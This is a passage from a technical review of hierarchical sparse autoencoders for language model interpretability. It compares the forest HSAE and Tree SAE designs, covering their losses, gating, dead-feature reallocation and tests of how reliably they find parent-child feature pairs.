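As a baseline, Luo and colleagues independently trained four SAEs of the same sizes and linked them with the same similarity rule. They compared the two forests in four ways.

The Hamming distance is based on predicting each parent's firing as the logical OR of its children's, so a parent should fire if at least one of its children does. The distance counts the parents for which this prediction is wrong, so lower is better. One of the two conditional probabilities is activation coverage, and the other is how often a given child fires when its parent does. Both are averages over all linked pairs.

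Each cell in the table shows the forest HSAE's result first and the baseline's second. All of these SAEs had an L0 of about 50.

| Model and layer | Parent fires when child does | Child fires when parent does | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.752 / 0.651 | 0.403 / 0.331 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.769 / 0.662 | 0.432 / 0.343 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 0.461 / 0.395 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
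| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 / 0.309 | 0.197 / 0.179 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

The forest HSAE did better on every measure, and its variance explained was within 0.002 of the baseline's in each row. At layer 13, its Hamming distance was about 41% lower than the baseline's at L0 values of both 80 and 100.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the method's success doesn't depend on the model. The Qwen results only partly support this. The forest HSAE still beat the baseline, but the average child fired without its parent about two-thirds of the time. The conditional probabilities give every pair equal weight, while features that fire often have more influence on the Hamming distance. In Qwen, parents and children that fire often may therefore agree much better than those that fire rarely.

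The fourth test used a language model, Qwen3-Max, to judge 5,000 linked pairs on whether one feature's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the other's. For each feature, the model received the ten text sequences with the strongest activations and five more sampled in proportion to activation strength. It identified this relationship significantly more often for the forest HSAE than for the baseline.

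This is the only one of the four tests based on meaning. But the prompt labelled the features "Neuron A" and "Neuron B" without indicating which was supposed to be the parent, and the judge didn't have to decide, so a pair linked the wrong way round could pass. The sample also favoured strong activations, so it would rarely include weak ones like those that made "Republican" look like a child of "time" in the study by Cao and colleagues.

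### Which parts of the method matter

Luo and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the method at a time and measured the Hamming distance again at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Hamming distance |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.3 |
| Without swapping | 22.2 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| A parent for every feature | 24.0 |
| Links fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| Without the parent-children loss | 29.7 |
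| Separately trained SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |

The paper calls both the parent-children loss and the swapping essential, but the loss without swapping still achieves 13.9 of the total improvement of 14.8. Swapping without the loss achieves 6.4, so it is useful by itself but largely duplicates the effect of the loss.

Updating the links during training and leaving some features without a parent both matter more than swapping. Luo and colleagues also infer from the version with at most two children per parent that language models divide concepts into more than two parts. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference is only 1.5 and the average parent has fewer than two children.

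### Agreement in firing and agreement in meaning

Both forests use the same dictionary sizes and linking rule, so the baseline isolates the effect of training the SAEs together. Joint training clearly makes linked features fire together more consistently. The parent-children loss trains them to do nearly that, so the improvement shows that the training works but is weaker evidence that the forest reflects the model's own concepts.

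Joint training could also improve these three scores without any gain in hierarchy, by producing more children that duplicate their parents. A parent with a single child that duplicates it would have a Hamming distance of 0 and both conditional probabilities equal to 1. Sibling features fired together no more often than in the baseline, which suggests that siblings aren't duplicates of one another, but a child could still duplicate its parent.

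Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) later tested for such copies in *When Trees Are Not Enough*. They trained their own version of the forest HSAE at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B to compare with their new design, which allows several parents per feature. They also compared the forest HSAE's links with links that a search found in a trained flat SAE. For both sets of links, they checked whether the relationship between the parent's and child's firings held up on new data, whether the child improved the reconstruction beyond what its parent provided, and whether a language model judged the pair meaningful from the two features' descriptions. The table shows the share of single-parent links that passed each check.

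| Check | Forest HSAE | Flat SAE, linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Firing relationship holds on new data | 92.9% | 71.5% |
| Child adds to the reconstruction | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| Relationship is meaningful | 56.9% | 69.1% |

An exact copy would fail the second check, so copies can't make up most of the forest. But the third result reverses Luo and colleagues' finding, since the forest's links were more reliable in their firings but less often meaningful than the links found afterwards.

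The two studies used different baselines, which may explain why they disagree. Luo and colleagues' rule gives a parent to 80% of the features in each finer SAE, in both the forest and the baseline. The search in the flat SAE could reject weak candidates and leave a feature without a parent. Shen and colleagues' own design could do the same, and it gave parents to only 23% of its features. The forest HSAE may therefore do worse on meaning partly because it has to link so many features.

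Overall, 51% of the forest's links passed all three checks, compared with 41% for the flat SAE. These rates aren't directly comparable because the flat SAE's rate includes links to several parents at once, which passed less often.

Shen and colleagues also used artificial data with 24 known concepts. The forest HSAE learned 23 of them, and a flat SAE learned all 24. But the HSAE found the correct parent for only two of the eight concepts that had exactly one parent. Learning the right features evidently doesn't guarantee the right links, though a method designed for thousands of features may not suit such a small problem.

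### Children that fire without their parents

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a child can fire while its parent is silent. At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, this happened in 23% of the average child's firings. If parents fired in 77% of their children's firings at every level, independently of the other levels, a feature in the finest SAE would fire together with its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent in only 46% of its firings.

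The parent-children loss discourages parents and children from firing separately but doesn't forbid it. Some of the links may also be wrong. Even when a link is correct, absorption in the coarser SAE could keep the parent from firing on exactly the cases the child covers. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatches come from their method or from activations that aren't hierarchical. They also note that four fixed levels may not suit every concept, since some may divide further than others.

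## Training a tree inside a single dictionary

Children in a forest HSAE sometimes fire without their parents, which the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues prevents. The Tree SAE also keeps all its features in one dictionary and adds their contributions into one reconstruction, so a "Monday" feature need not include the general time direction, which its parent can supply.

The expert H-SAE from Muchane and colleagues had a tree inside its feature set before the Tree SAE did, although Cao and colleagues call the Tree SAE the first. The expert H-SAE attached every child to a parent and let the child run only when the parent fired. The Tree SAE added deeper trees, a variable number of children per parent, and children that can move to a new parent during training.

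Plascencia traces the parent-child idea to older work on sparse coding. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010) arranged dictionary vectors in a tree chosen in advance and used a sparsity penalty that followed the tree. The vectors learned from patches of natural images came to fit the tree, and this improved reconstruction. The Tree SAE replaces the penalty with a strict rule and learns part of the tree's shape during training.

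### Tree layers and parent indices

The encoder and decoder are those of an ordinary TopK SAE, but the features fall into groups, which the paper calls "privilege layers". This report calls them "tree layers" to avoid confusion with the language model's own layers. The first tree layer is meant for the broadest features.

Each feature has a parent index that identifies its parent, which can be in any earlier tree layer. Features with no real parent, including all those in the first tree layer, point to an imaginary root that is always active. With four tree layers, a chain can contain up to four features, but a feature in the fourth layer can also be a direct child of one in the first, or of the root.

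Cao and colleagues trained versions with two and four tree layers. The table shows the number of features in each layer and how many are active at a time in the sparsest setting (an L0 of 32).

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer version, features | 6,144 | 18,432 | – | – |
| Two-layer version, active | 26 | 6 | – | – |
| Four-layer version, features | 1,536 | 3,072 | 9,216 | 10,752 |
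| Four-layer version, active | 21 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Each tree layer has its own limit on active features. To choose the limits, Cao and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with the same groups and rounded the average number of active features in each group. This makes the two designs easier to compare, but the Tree SAE's limits therefore come from a design without a tree.

The limits also heavily favour the first tree layer. In the four-layer version, that layer holds 6% of the features but supplies 21 of the 32 active ones. Its average feature fires about once in 73 tokens, compared with about once in 5,400 for the fourth tree layer.

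### The gate

The rule that silences a child works as a gate on its activation. If f is a feature's activation before the gate and f* its activation afterwards, then

f*_child = f_child · 1(f*_parent > 0)

The function 1(·) equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Features attached to the root keep their activation unchanged.

The condition uses the parent's activation after the parent's own gate, so an inactive feature turns off all its descendants. Suppose "Monday" is a child of "weekday", which is a child of "time". If "time" is inactive, "weekday" and "Monday" are inactive too, however high their scores are.

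The gate therefore forces activation coverage to be exactly 1 for every linked pair, and for every feature paired with its grandparent or great-grandparent. It also prevents the usual form of absorption between linked features, because "time" must be active whenever its child is.

However, the gate only requires the parent's activation to be above zero, so a parent that fires at 0.01 lets its child through at full strength. The parent can therefore fire much too weakly on inputs where the child is strong, which Grandien and colleagues call a "soft" form of absorption. An unrelated parent can also open the gate with a very small activation. This is how "Republican" and "Democrat" could end up under the time feature, which fires only weakly on those words.

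The gate also does not apply to features without a link. A "Monday" feature attached directly to the root can still absorb the time direction, so that the "time" feature fails to fire on Monday.

The gate also passes no gradient to the parent, because a small change in the parent's score usually doesn't open or close it. If an inactive parent blocks a useful child, training gets no signal through the gate to make the parent fire. The parent can learn to fire on those inputs only if its own decoder vector helps reconstruct them.

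### The loss over cumulative layers

That incentive comes from the reconstruction loss. Let x̂ₜ be the contribution of tree layer t. The loss is

L_recons(x) = Σₗ ‖x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ − x‖²

This is the loss that Bussmann and colleagues use for Matryoshka SAEs, with tree layers as the groups.

The cumulative loss is meant to encourage the reconstruction condition, under which the parent's and child's decoder vectors both point towards the child concept. The first tree layer has to reconstruct as much of "Monday" as it can without the "Monday" feature. A parent that contributes the general time direction reduces the reconstruction error, and the child can then supply the rest.

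In a Matryoshka SAE, the nested loss does not protect against absorption when a parent and child are in the same group. In a Tree SAE, linked features are never in the same tree layer, because a parent always comes from an earlier one. But a broad concept and its special case can still end up in the same layer without a link. About 62% of all feature pairs share a tree layer in the two-layer version, and 35% in the four-layer version.

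The parent index doesn't appear in the loss. Each term depends on the combined output of whole tree layers, and the first tree layer has 21 or 26 active features at an L0 of 32. If "Republican" is wrongly attached to "time", a politics feature in the first tree layer can still supply the general political direction and make the reconstruction good. So the loss encourages the first tree layer as a whole to cover the child's concept, but doesn't require the assigned parent to do it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their trees still contain pairs that violate the reconstruction condition.

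A second loss is adapted from the one that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead features. Cao and colleagues select the 256 dead features with the highest scores and define a separate version for each tree layer:

L_aux,l(x) = ‖êₗ + x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ − x‖²

Here êₗ is the output of the selected dead features in tree layer l, which are trained to reconstruct the error left by the first l tree layers. The total loss is L_recons plus these terms, each with its own weight αₗ. The paper argues that a dead child will learn the error its parent leaves, as the reconstruction condition requires. But as with the main loss, the error is what all the active features together leave, not one parent alone. The paper's main SAEs also set the weight to zero for every tree layer except the first, so any pressure towards the reconstruction condition in those SAEs has to come from the cumulative loss.

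### What Proposition 1 proves

Cao and colleagues support the cumulative loss with a proof, their Proposition 1. The proof covers an input with a single concept, whose direction is d*, and a parent and child feature that both fire on that input. S_p is the dot product of the parent's decoder vector with d*, and S_c is the dot product of the child's decoder vector with d*. The reconstruction score is the smaller of S_p and S_c.

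The proof first argues that the loss pushes the two decoder vectors towards orthogonality. It then sets both activations to the values that minimise the loss. If the vectors are exactly orthogonal, these values are S_p and S_c, and the losses become

cumulative loss = 2 − 2S_p² − S_c²

ordinary loss = 1 − S_p² − S_c²

The ordinary loss counts only the final reconstruction. The cumulative loss counts S_p² twice because the parent contributes to both reconstructions, while the child contributes only to the second. The table compares three ways of dividing the reconstruction between parent and child.

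| Arrangement | S_p | S_c | Reconstruction score | Cumulative loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent is unrelated and the child does everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parent and child contribute equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The parent learns the child's concept outright | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is the same in every row, so minimising it does not favour a related parent over an unrelated one. The cumulative loss is useful because it penalises the unrelated parent.

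But the proposition is also meant to show that training leads to a good hierarchical pair. Its conclusion is that the cumulative loss produces either a high reconstruction score or a parent that learns the child's concept directly. Under the formula, minimizing the loss always leads to the second outcome. For orthogonal vectors, S_p² + S_c² can't exceed 1, so the lowest possible cumulative loss for a given S_p is 1 − S_p². This falls as the parent moves towards d*, the child's concept, and reaches zero when the parent matches it. The child then adds nothing, and the reconstruction score is 0.

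The paper plots the loss for every combination of S_p and S_c between 0 and 1, which makes a high score look more attractive than it is. The plot includes the corner where both equal 1 and the loss is negative, but Cao and colleagues note that this corner is impossible because two nearly orthogonal vectors can't both match d*.

### Why siblings favour a shared parent

Training pushes a parent to stay general only if it has several children, because copying one of them would make it a poor match for the rest. Proposition 1 doesn't cover this case, so the following calculation goes beyond the paper.

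In a simple example, the child concepts "Monday" and "Tuesday" are equally common, never occur together, and have directions of length one that are 60 degrees apart. A parent pointing halfway between them is 30 degrees from each, so it leaves an error of sin²(30°) = 0.25 in the first tree layer on every input. A parent pointing in the same direction as "Monday" leaves no error on "Monday" but sin²(60°) = 0.75 on "Tuesday", for an average of 0.375. An unrelated parent leaves an error of 1. In all three cases, the children can reduce the final error to 0.

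The cumulative loss is therefore 0.25 for the shared parent, 0.375 for the copy and 1 for the unrelated parent. No other single direction gives a lower cumulative loss than the shared one. The ordinary loss is 0 in each case, so it can't be used to distinguish a shared parent from an unrelated one.

The advantage of sharing depends on what the children have in common. If their directions were 90 degrees apart, a shared parent and a copy of one child would both leave an average error of 0.5, so minimizing the loss would not favor either.

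The shared direction also differs slightly from the general concept. For example, "Monday" could be (p + r₁)/√2 and "Tuesday" could be (p + r₂)/√2, where p is the time direction, r₁ and r₂ are refinements, and all three are orthogonal unit vectors. The two days are then 60 degrees apart. The direction halfway between them is (2p + r₁ + r₂)/√6, which contains some of each refinement and is 35 degrees from p. With more children, the refinements contribute less to the shared direction. The table also covers seven equally common weekdays.

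| Parent's direction | First-layer error, two children | First-layer error, seven children |
|---|---|---|
| Best shared direction | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Copy of one child | 0.375 | 0.64 |
| The general direction p alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated to any child | 1 | 1 |

A parent that represents only "time" has a higher loss than a copy of "Monday" when there are two children, but a lower loss when there are seven. With seven children, the best shared direction is only 21 degrees from p. Large families should therefore produce cleaner parents than small ones.

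When one child is more common than the others, the parent shifts toward that child and away from the general concept. If "Monday" were three times as common as "Tuesday", the best shared direction in the two-child case would be about 10 degrees from "Monday" and 50 from "Tuesday". At nine to one, it would be only 3 degrees from "Monday", making the parent almost a copy of that child.

This is feature hedging, the mixing that Chanin and colleagues found in SAEs with too few features. In one of their examples, the child is present in three-quarters of the parent's inputs, and the best single feature is tilted 40 degrees towards the child. An equal mixture would be tilted 45 degrees.

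The first tree layer faces the same pressure because it has to reconstruct inputs alone with only 1,536 or 6,144 features, and the gate doesn't relieve that pressure. Cao and colleagues don't measure hedging, so it isn't clear how general their parent features are.

### Moving dead children to other parents

In a fixed tree, a child under a parent that never fires can't fire either, so it receives no gradient and stays dead. Cao and colleagues therefore periodically pause training to move dead children to parents where they would be more useful.

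The first step is to decide how many children each parent should have. Every possible parent gets a capacity C, and each child of a parent with k children gets a payoff of C/k, which represents its chance to fire and learn. The aim is to maximize the lowest payoff among parents that have children.

A greedy algorithm solves this exactly by assigning children one at a time, each to the parent whose payoff would be highest after receiving it. Suppose parents A, B and C have capacities of 12, 7 and 2, and there are five children to assign. The table shows what each parent's payoff would be if it received the next child.

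| Child | A | B | C | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 7 | 2 | A |
| Second | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Third | 6 | 3.5 | 2 | A |
| Fourth | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | A |
| Fifth | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | B |

A ends up with three children, B with two and C with none. The payoffs are 12/3 = 4 for A and 7/2 = 3.5 for B, so the lowest is 3.5.

The paper's Theorem 4.1 gives a way to check that no other allocation does better. A lowest payoff of at least τ is possible exactly when

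Σ ⌊C/τ⌋ ≥ number of children

The brackets mean rounding down, and the sum runs over the parents. Each term is the largest number of children a parent can take while still offering τ. For τ = 3.5, the terms are 3, 2 and 0, which add up to five. For any higher τ, B can take at most one child, so the sum is at most four.

The resulting numbers are targets for how many living children each parent should have. The algorithm moves only dead children, assigning them to the first parents it finds that have fewer living children than their targets. A child therefore keeps its parent as long as it fires. The forest HSAE, by contrast, compares all its features again at every reassignment.

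The algorithm doesn't use meaning either. A parent's capacity is the training loss summed over the inputs on which it fired. Cao and colleagues reason that if the total is high, either the parent fires often, which gives its children more chances to learn, or the reconstruction on its inputs is poor, which suggests that it needs children. A parent must also fire at least once in 50,000 tokens, because they observed that rarer features shouldn't be divided further.

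This measure of capacity favours very frequent features. If the loss were the same on every token, a feature that fired on 20% of tokens would have 200 times the capacity of one that fired on 0.1%, and a target about 200 times as high. The rule would therefore move many children to a parent like the "PCA feature", which has no evident theme. Whether a child becomes a special case of its new parent depends entirely on what it learns after the move.

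### The training recipe

The main Tree SAEs have 24,576 features and use activations from layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Cao and colleagues trained them on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large public collection of text, at L0 values of 32, 48, 64 and 80. Training took about 98,000 steps, with batches of 5,120 tokens. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001 and rescaled the decoder vectors to length one after every step.

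The first reallocation comes after 3,000 steps. The interval then increases "by two" each time, up to a maximum of 10,000 steps. This presumably means it doubles, because adding two steps at a time would never get near the maximum. If so, there are six reallocations in the first half of training, the last at about step 49,000.

At about step 50,000, Cao and colleagues attach all remaining dead features to the root. The gate no longer restricts them, so they can fire on any input. This improved reconstruction and reduced the number of dead features. It also leaves some features in the later tree layers without a parent feature, and these behave much like ordinary Matryoshka features. The paper doesn't report how many there are, so it's hard to tell how much of the dictionary belongs to a tree of more than one feature.

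The auxiliary loss has a weight of 1/32 in the first tree layer and zero in the others. Cao and colleagues found that this gave better reconstruction than using the loss in every tree layer, but produced more dead features. On Gemma 2 2B, they found that a weight of 1/128 in all four tree layers could help. Reserving some children for the root also helped reduce dead features on that model. The best settings therefore seem to depend on the language model.

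### Two accounts of dead features

The paper's two accounts of dead features seem to conflict. One experiment compares four-layer Tree SAEs with and without reallocation at an L0 of 32, the hardest setting for keeping features alive. With reallocation, almost no features in any tree layer were dead from step 40,000 onwards. Without it, 8% of the third tree layer (about 740 features) was dead, although the second tree layer had recovered by the end. Yet Cao and colleagues list as a limitation that the Tree SAE has a high number of dead features compared with other SAEs.

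The auxiliary loss probably explains the difference. Both runs in the experiment used it in all tree layers, while the main recipe uses it only in the first. The near-zero rate therefore applies to a version that the main results don't use, and the paper doesn't report a rate for the main version. The experiment shows that reallocation helps when the auxiliary loss is active in all tree layers, but not that reallocation would be enough without that loss.

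Some of the Tree SAE's dead features may come from the nested loss and the low L0 rather than from the gate. Matryoshka SAEs have no gate, but in *SynthSAEBench* they had more dead features than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was 15, even with an auxiliary loss. Many of these features still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. Adapting the auxiliary loss to the nested groups left fewer features dead and improved the SAE.

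The gate makes learning even harder for children of rare parents. A child counts as dead if it doesn't fire for 10 million tokens. A parent that fires at the lowest rate allowed, once in 50,000 tokens, is active only 200 times in that span. Its children can learn only from those 200 tokens, and they still have to compete for a place among the active features on each one.

Cao and colleagues don't expect a better allocation algorithm to solve the problem. They suggest a soft gate instead, which would gradually reduce a child's activation when its parent is weak. Such a gate could have a slope, so training could adjust the parent to let a useful child through. But it would probably let some children fire without their parents, so coverage would no longer be guaranteed.

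### What the trees contain

Cao and colleagues describe the trees under two randomly chosen features. The first feature, from a two-layer SAE with an L0 of 48, fires on adjectives before a noun. Its children divide these into cases such as "subsequent", "various" and "wanted". The second, from a four-layer SAE with an L0 of 80, fires on the names of organisations and the text around them. One branch separates company names from the rest, and deeper levels make finer distinctions.

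Both trees run from general to specific, as intended. But some children in the adjective tree appear to stand for a single word, so the tree is closer to a list of common adjectives than to a classification of them. The random sample is too small to show how many trees make sense.

The researchers also looked at how the children of one parent are arranged in activation space. For each of three parents, they collected activations on which its children fired and reduced them to the two dimensions in which they varied most. They then drew the children's encoder rows in the same plane. For two parents, the rows pointed towards the children's clusters of activations. For the third, one child's row pointed the opposite way. Cao and colleagues attribute such failures to children that fire on the same inputs, or to a plane that doesn't separate them well.

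They see this as evidence that a Tree SAE can help researchers study the geometry of a concept's special cases. Encoder rows are a sensible choice for this because, by the paper's own analysis, a child's row has almost no overlap with the parent's decoder vector, so it should show what sets the child apart. But an encoder row determines which inputs a feature fires on, so it should point towards those inputs in any SAE. The plots show that siblings occupy different regions, but not that these regions match real subdivisions of the parent's concept.

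A larger test measured how often children of the same parent fire together, since children that often do might be duplicates. At an L0 of 32, the average rate was 1.3% in the two-layer version and 1.0% in the four-layer version. At an L0 of 80, the rates rose to 2.7% and 2.8%. Cao and colleagues conclude that the children represent different aspects of their parents.

The low rates make duplicates unlikely, and they fit the weekday calculation's assumption that siblings are mutually exclusive. But the limits on active features would keep the rates low anyway. At an L0 of 32, the two-layer version has about 26 active features in the first tree layer and only about 6 in the second, so two children of the same parent will seldom be active together even if they divide its cases arbitrarily. A very low rate also isn't always desirable, since a good dictionary would activate both "corgi" and "puppy"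 for a corgi puppy. The Tree SAE allows this, unlike the expert H-SAE.

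## Finding parent-child pairs and testing them against flat dictionaries

A Tree SAE stores a parent for each child feature, while a TopK, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAE is only a list of features. To compare them, Cao and colleagues searched the lists for parent-child pairs and built a test that judges found and stored pairs by the same standard. Their Tree SAE did much better than the other designs, but parts of the test probably favour it.

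### Searching a dictionary without links

The search needs a large sample of text and a record of which features fire on each token. For a single dictionary, it can run as follows:

1. Count how often each feature fires and how often each pair of features fires together.
2. Drop features that fired only a few times, and set aside the most frequent ones.
3. Compute coverage twice for every pair, with each feature as the parent in turn, and keep the direction with the higher value. If both values are close to 1, the features are probably duplicates.
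4. Keep the pairs whose coverage exceeds a threshold.
5. Decide whether a child may have several parents.
6. Train a linear probe for each remaining child, and check that both decoder vectors point towards the child concept.

The counting takes little compute. A dictionary of 24,576 features has about 604 million ordered pairs, but a token with 32 active features adds to the counts of only 992 of them. The probes take more compute. Each probe depends only on the child, so checking a whole dictionary could take up to 24,576 probes.

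Very rare features need to be removed because they can easily have perfect coverage by chance. Very frequent features do more damage if the search is for the best parent of each child, because a single feature, such as the meaningless "PCA feature", can end up as the parent of much of the dictionary. If the search is for the children of each parent, the PCA feature affects only its own list of children.

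There is no natural cut-off for "too frequent". At an L0 of 32, a rule that removes every feature firing on at least 10% of tokens would remove at most 320 features, because the firing rates of all features add up to 32. But it could remove a genuine feature for something as common as nouns.

### One parent or several

Bussmann and colleagues searched for parent-child pairs across six SAEs with 30 to 10,000 features, and kept only each feature's best parent to make the trees easier to draw. They caution that the trees don't represent the model's whole structure, and use them to pick out small groups of features that may show absorption.

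Within a single dictionary, some extra parents are grandparents. Suppose "weekday", "time" and "capitalised word" are all candidate parents of "Monday" with coverage 1. Since "time" also has coverage 1 with "weekday", the direct link from "time" to "Monday" is redundant and can be removed. The link from "capitalised word" should stay, because neither it nor "weekday" covers the other. If each child may have only one parent, another rule is needed, because all three candidates tie on coverage. Choosing the least frequent candidate would probably select "weekday", the most specific.

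A search should also be able to leave a feature without a parent, as Shen and colleagues' search of a flat SAE could.

### Versions of masked cosine similarity

Most searches use masked cosine similarity (MCS) instead of plain coverage. The original version computes the cosine similarity between the activations of features A and B on the tokens where A fires, does the same for the tokens where B fires, and keeps the larger value. Swapping A and B gives the same score, so the score doesn't show which feature is the parent. That matters less when A and B come from dictionaries of different sizes, because the feature from the smaller dictionary can be taken as the parent.

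The version Bussmann and colleagues used for their trees is directed because it uses only the tokens on which the candidate child fires. They scaled it by the ratio of the child's highest activation to the parent's, hoping to give less weight to features that barely fire.

Cao and colleagues added a binary version, which replaces every activation above zero with 1. They call the result a correlation, but it has to be a cosine similarity, because the child's value is 1 on every token considered and a correlation with a constant is undefined. If the child fires on n tokens and the parent fires on a share c of them, then

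binary MCS = cn / (√n · √(cn)) = √c

So binary MCS is the square root of coverage and ranks pairs in the same order. The threshold of 0.6 that Bussmann and colleagues used for their graded score would correspond to a coverage of only 0.36 here.

To see how the versions differ, suppose "Monday" fires on four tokens with activations of 3, 3, 1 and 1, and never fires above 3.

| Candidate parent | Activations on the four tokens | Highest activation anywhere | Binary | Graded | Binary, scaled | Graded, scaled |
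|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time" | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "Time" with a gap | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated and weak | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated and erratic | 0.1, 0.1, 3, 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |

The graded score is higher for the "time" feature that misses half the cases, because that feature fires where "Monday" is strongest. But it does rule out the erratic feature, which passes under the binary score.

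Scaling makes the results worse in this example. It halves the scores of both "time" features because they fire strongly on other words, as a broad feature might well do. It also fails to catch the weak unrelated feature, because it compares the highest activations anywhere in the text. The warning sign is the parent's weak activation on the child's own tokens, as with "Republican" and the time feature.

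Cao and colleagues compared the four directed versions by how many of each version's pairs passed the reconstruction test described below. The unscaled binary version did best at every L0, and the scaled graded version, from Bussmann and colleagues, did worst. Cao and colleagues therefore used unscaled binary MCS throughout their main comparison.

However, they ran this comparison only on Tree SAEs, where the gate favors the binary version. A stored child can't fire without its parent, so it always has the highest possible binary score, while its graded score can be lower. Flat SAEs have no such guarantee, and a different version might suit them better. The main comparison may therefore understate how many good pairs a search could find in flat SAEs.

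### Other ways to link features

A search can also compare decoder vectors. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* uses their cosine similarity to decide whether features from two SAEs trained on the same layer match. It uses decoder vectors rather than encoder rows because an encoder row has to avoid interference from other features as well as detect its own, while the decoder vector determines the feature's effect on the model. This method suits a search for a feature's counterparts and finer versions across dictionaries, but not a search within one dictionary, where a faithful parent and child have nearly orthogonal decoder vectors.

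Researchers can also treat the features as points in a graph and connect those that often fire together. One symmetric measure divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does. A parent that fires on 10% of tokens and a child that fires on 0.1% would score only 0.01, even if the parent fires every time the child does. Two siblings or two related topics could easily score higher. Such a graph may show groups of related features, but finding parents requires a directed measure.

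The meaning of "firing together" also depends on the input. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* uses SAEs trained on text embeddings, where the features describe whole documents, so features for every topic a document discusses can fire on the same input. "Telescope" and "galaxy" might often fire together on astronomy papers, although neither is a kind of the other.

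### The top-five test

For their pair test, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parent features from the more frequent half of each SAE's dictionary, since frequent features are more likely to have children. For the TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, they used MCS to collect candidate children. For the Tree SAE, they used both MCS and the stored links, taking the same number of children from each. If a parent had seven stored children, for example, they also took the seven features with the highest MCS.

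For every candidate child, they trained a linear probe on the tokens where the child fired and ranked every decoder vector in the dictionary by how closely it matched the probe's direction. A pair passed if both parent and child ranked in the top five. The score is the share of candidate pairs that passed.

In the main comparison, on GPT-2 small, the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs had the same dictionary size and the same four L0 values as the Tree SAEs. The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) had only an upper limit on active features, so its L0 varied by input and didn't match the others exactly.

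Tree SAEs had a substantially higher share of passing pairs than the other three designs, whether the pairs came from the stored links or from MCS. Within the Tree SAE, the stored links did slightly better than MCS. Cao and colleagues observed that pairs found by MCS were often less coherent and joined unrelated concepts.

They repeated the test on smaller and larger dictionaries, comparing only the Tree and Matryoshka SAEs. The smaller ones had 6,144 features and an L0 of 8, and the larger ones had 49,152 features and an L0 of 64. Again, the Tree SAE had more passing pairs, and its stored links were more accurate than MCS.

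The two designs match only roughly at the smallest size. The four-layer Tree SAE had 5, 1, 1 and 1 active features in its layers, while the corresponding groups of the Matryoshka SAE averaged 5.25, 0.41, 0.89 and 1.45. Rounding therefore gave the Tree SAE's second layer more than twice as many active features as the corresponding Matryoshka group.

The gate may help explain the small gap between stored links and MCS, because it gives every stored child coverage 1 and so a share of the top MCS score. MCS can choose a different feature only if that feature also has coverage 1, such as a grandchild or a feature that happens to fire only with the parent, so the two lists may overlap a good deal. The result suggests that the stored links contain some information beyond perfect coverage, but it is weak evidence of how they compare with links from an independent search.

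### What a pass means

If the child takes one of the top five places, only four remain for the other 24,575 features, so a randomly chosen parent has about a 0.016% chance of passing. A pass is therefore good evidence that the parent's decoder vector is related to the inputs on which the child fires.

The parent's rank is the informative part of the test. The probe is trained to detect when the child fires, so the child's decoder vector should usually match it closely. The match can still fail if the child fires on one thing and adds another to the reconstruction, but this tests the child feature, not its relationship with the parent.

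A parent can also miss the top five because of crowding. Suppose a dictionary has five features for "Monday" in different contexts, all with similar decoder vectors. They could fill the top five and push out the "time" feature, even if its vector correctly points towards "Monday". On another measure in the same study, TopK features were more similar to one another than Tree or Matryoshka features were, and MP-SAE features were more similar still, so crowding could lower the scores of TopK and MP-SAE in particular. Crowding also makes scores harder to compare across dictionary sizes, because the top five is a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary.

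The hedging that Chanin and colleagues found in nested dictionaries can also improve results on this test. In the two-concept example, a faithful parent has a cosine of 0.71 with the normalised sum of p and c. A parent tilted 22.5 degrees towards its child has a cosine of 0.92, so it's more likely to rank in the top five, even though it represents the general concept less accurately. This could favour Tree and Matryoshka SAEs over TopK. It doesn't readily explain the Tree SAE's lead over Matryoshka, because both use the nested loss.

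### How the gate could help an unrelated parent

The gate is the main difference between the Tree and Matryoshka SAEs, and it also changes the labels used to train the probe. A token that contains the child's concept is labeled negative if it doesn't activate the parent, which can train the probe to detect the parent. Cao and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen.

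Suppose two unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions p and c, and each occurs independently in 10% of inputs. One feature detects p, and another detects c.

| | Without a gate | With p as the parent of c |
|---|---|---|
| The c feature fires on | Every input with c | Only inputs with both p and c |
| Average input when it fires | 0.1p + c | p + c |
| Average input when it doesn't | 0.1p | 0.09p + 0.09c |
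| Difference | c | 0.91p + 0.91c |
| Cosine of the difference with p | 0 | 0.71 |

Without the gate, p would be unrelated to the probe's direction and would fail the test, but the gate raises its score to that of a faithful parent even though the concepts are unrelated.

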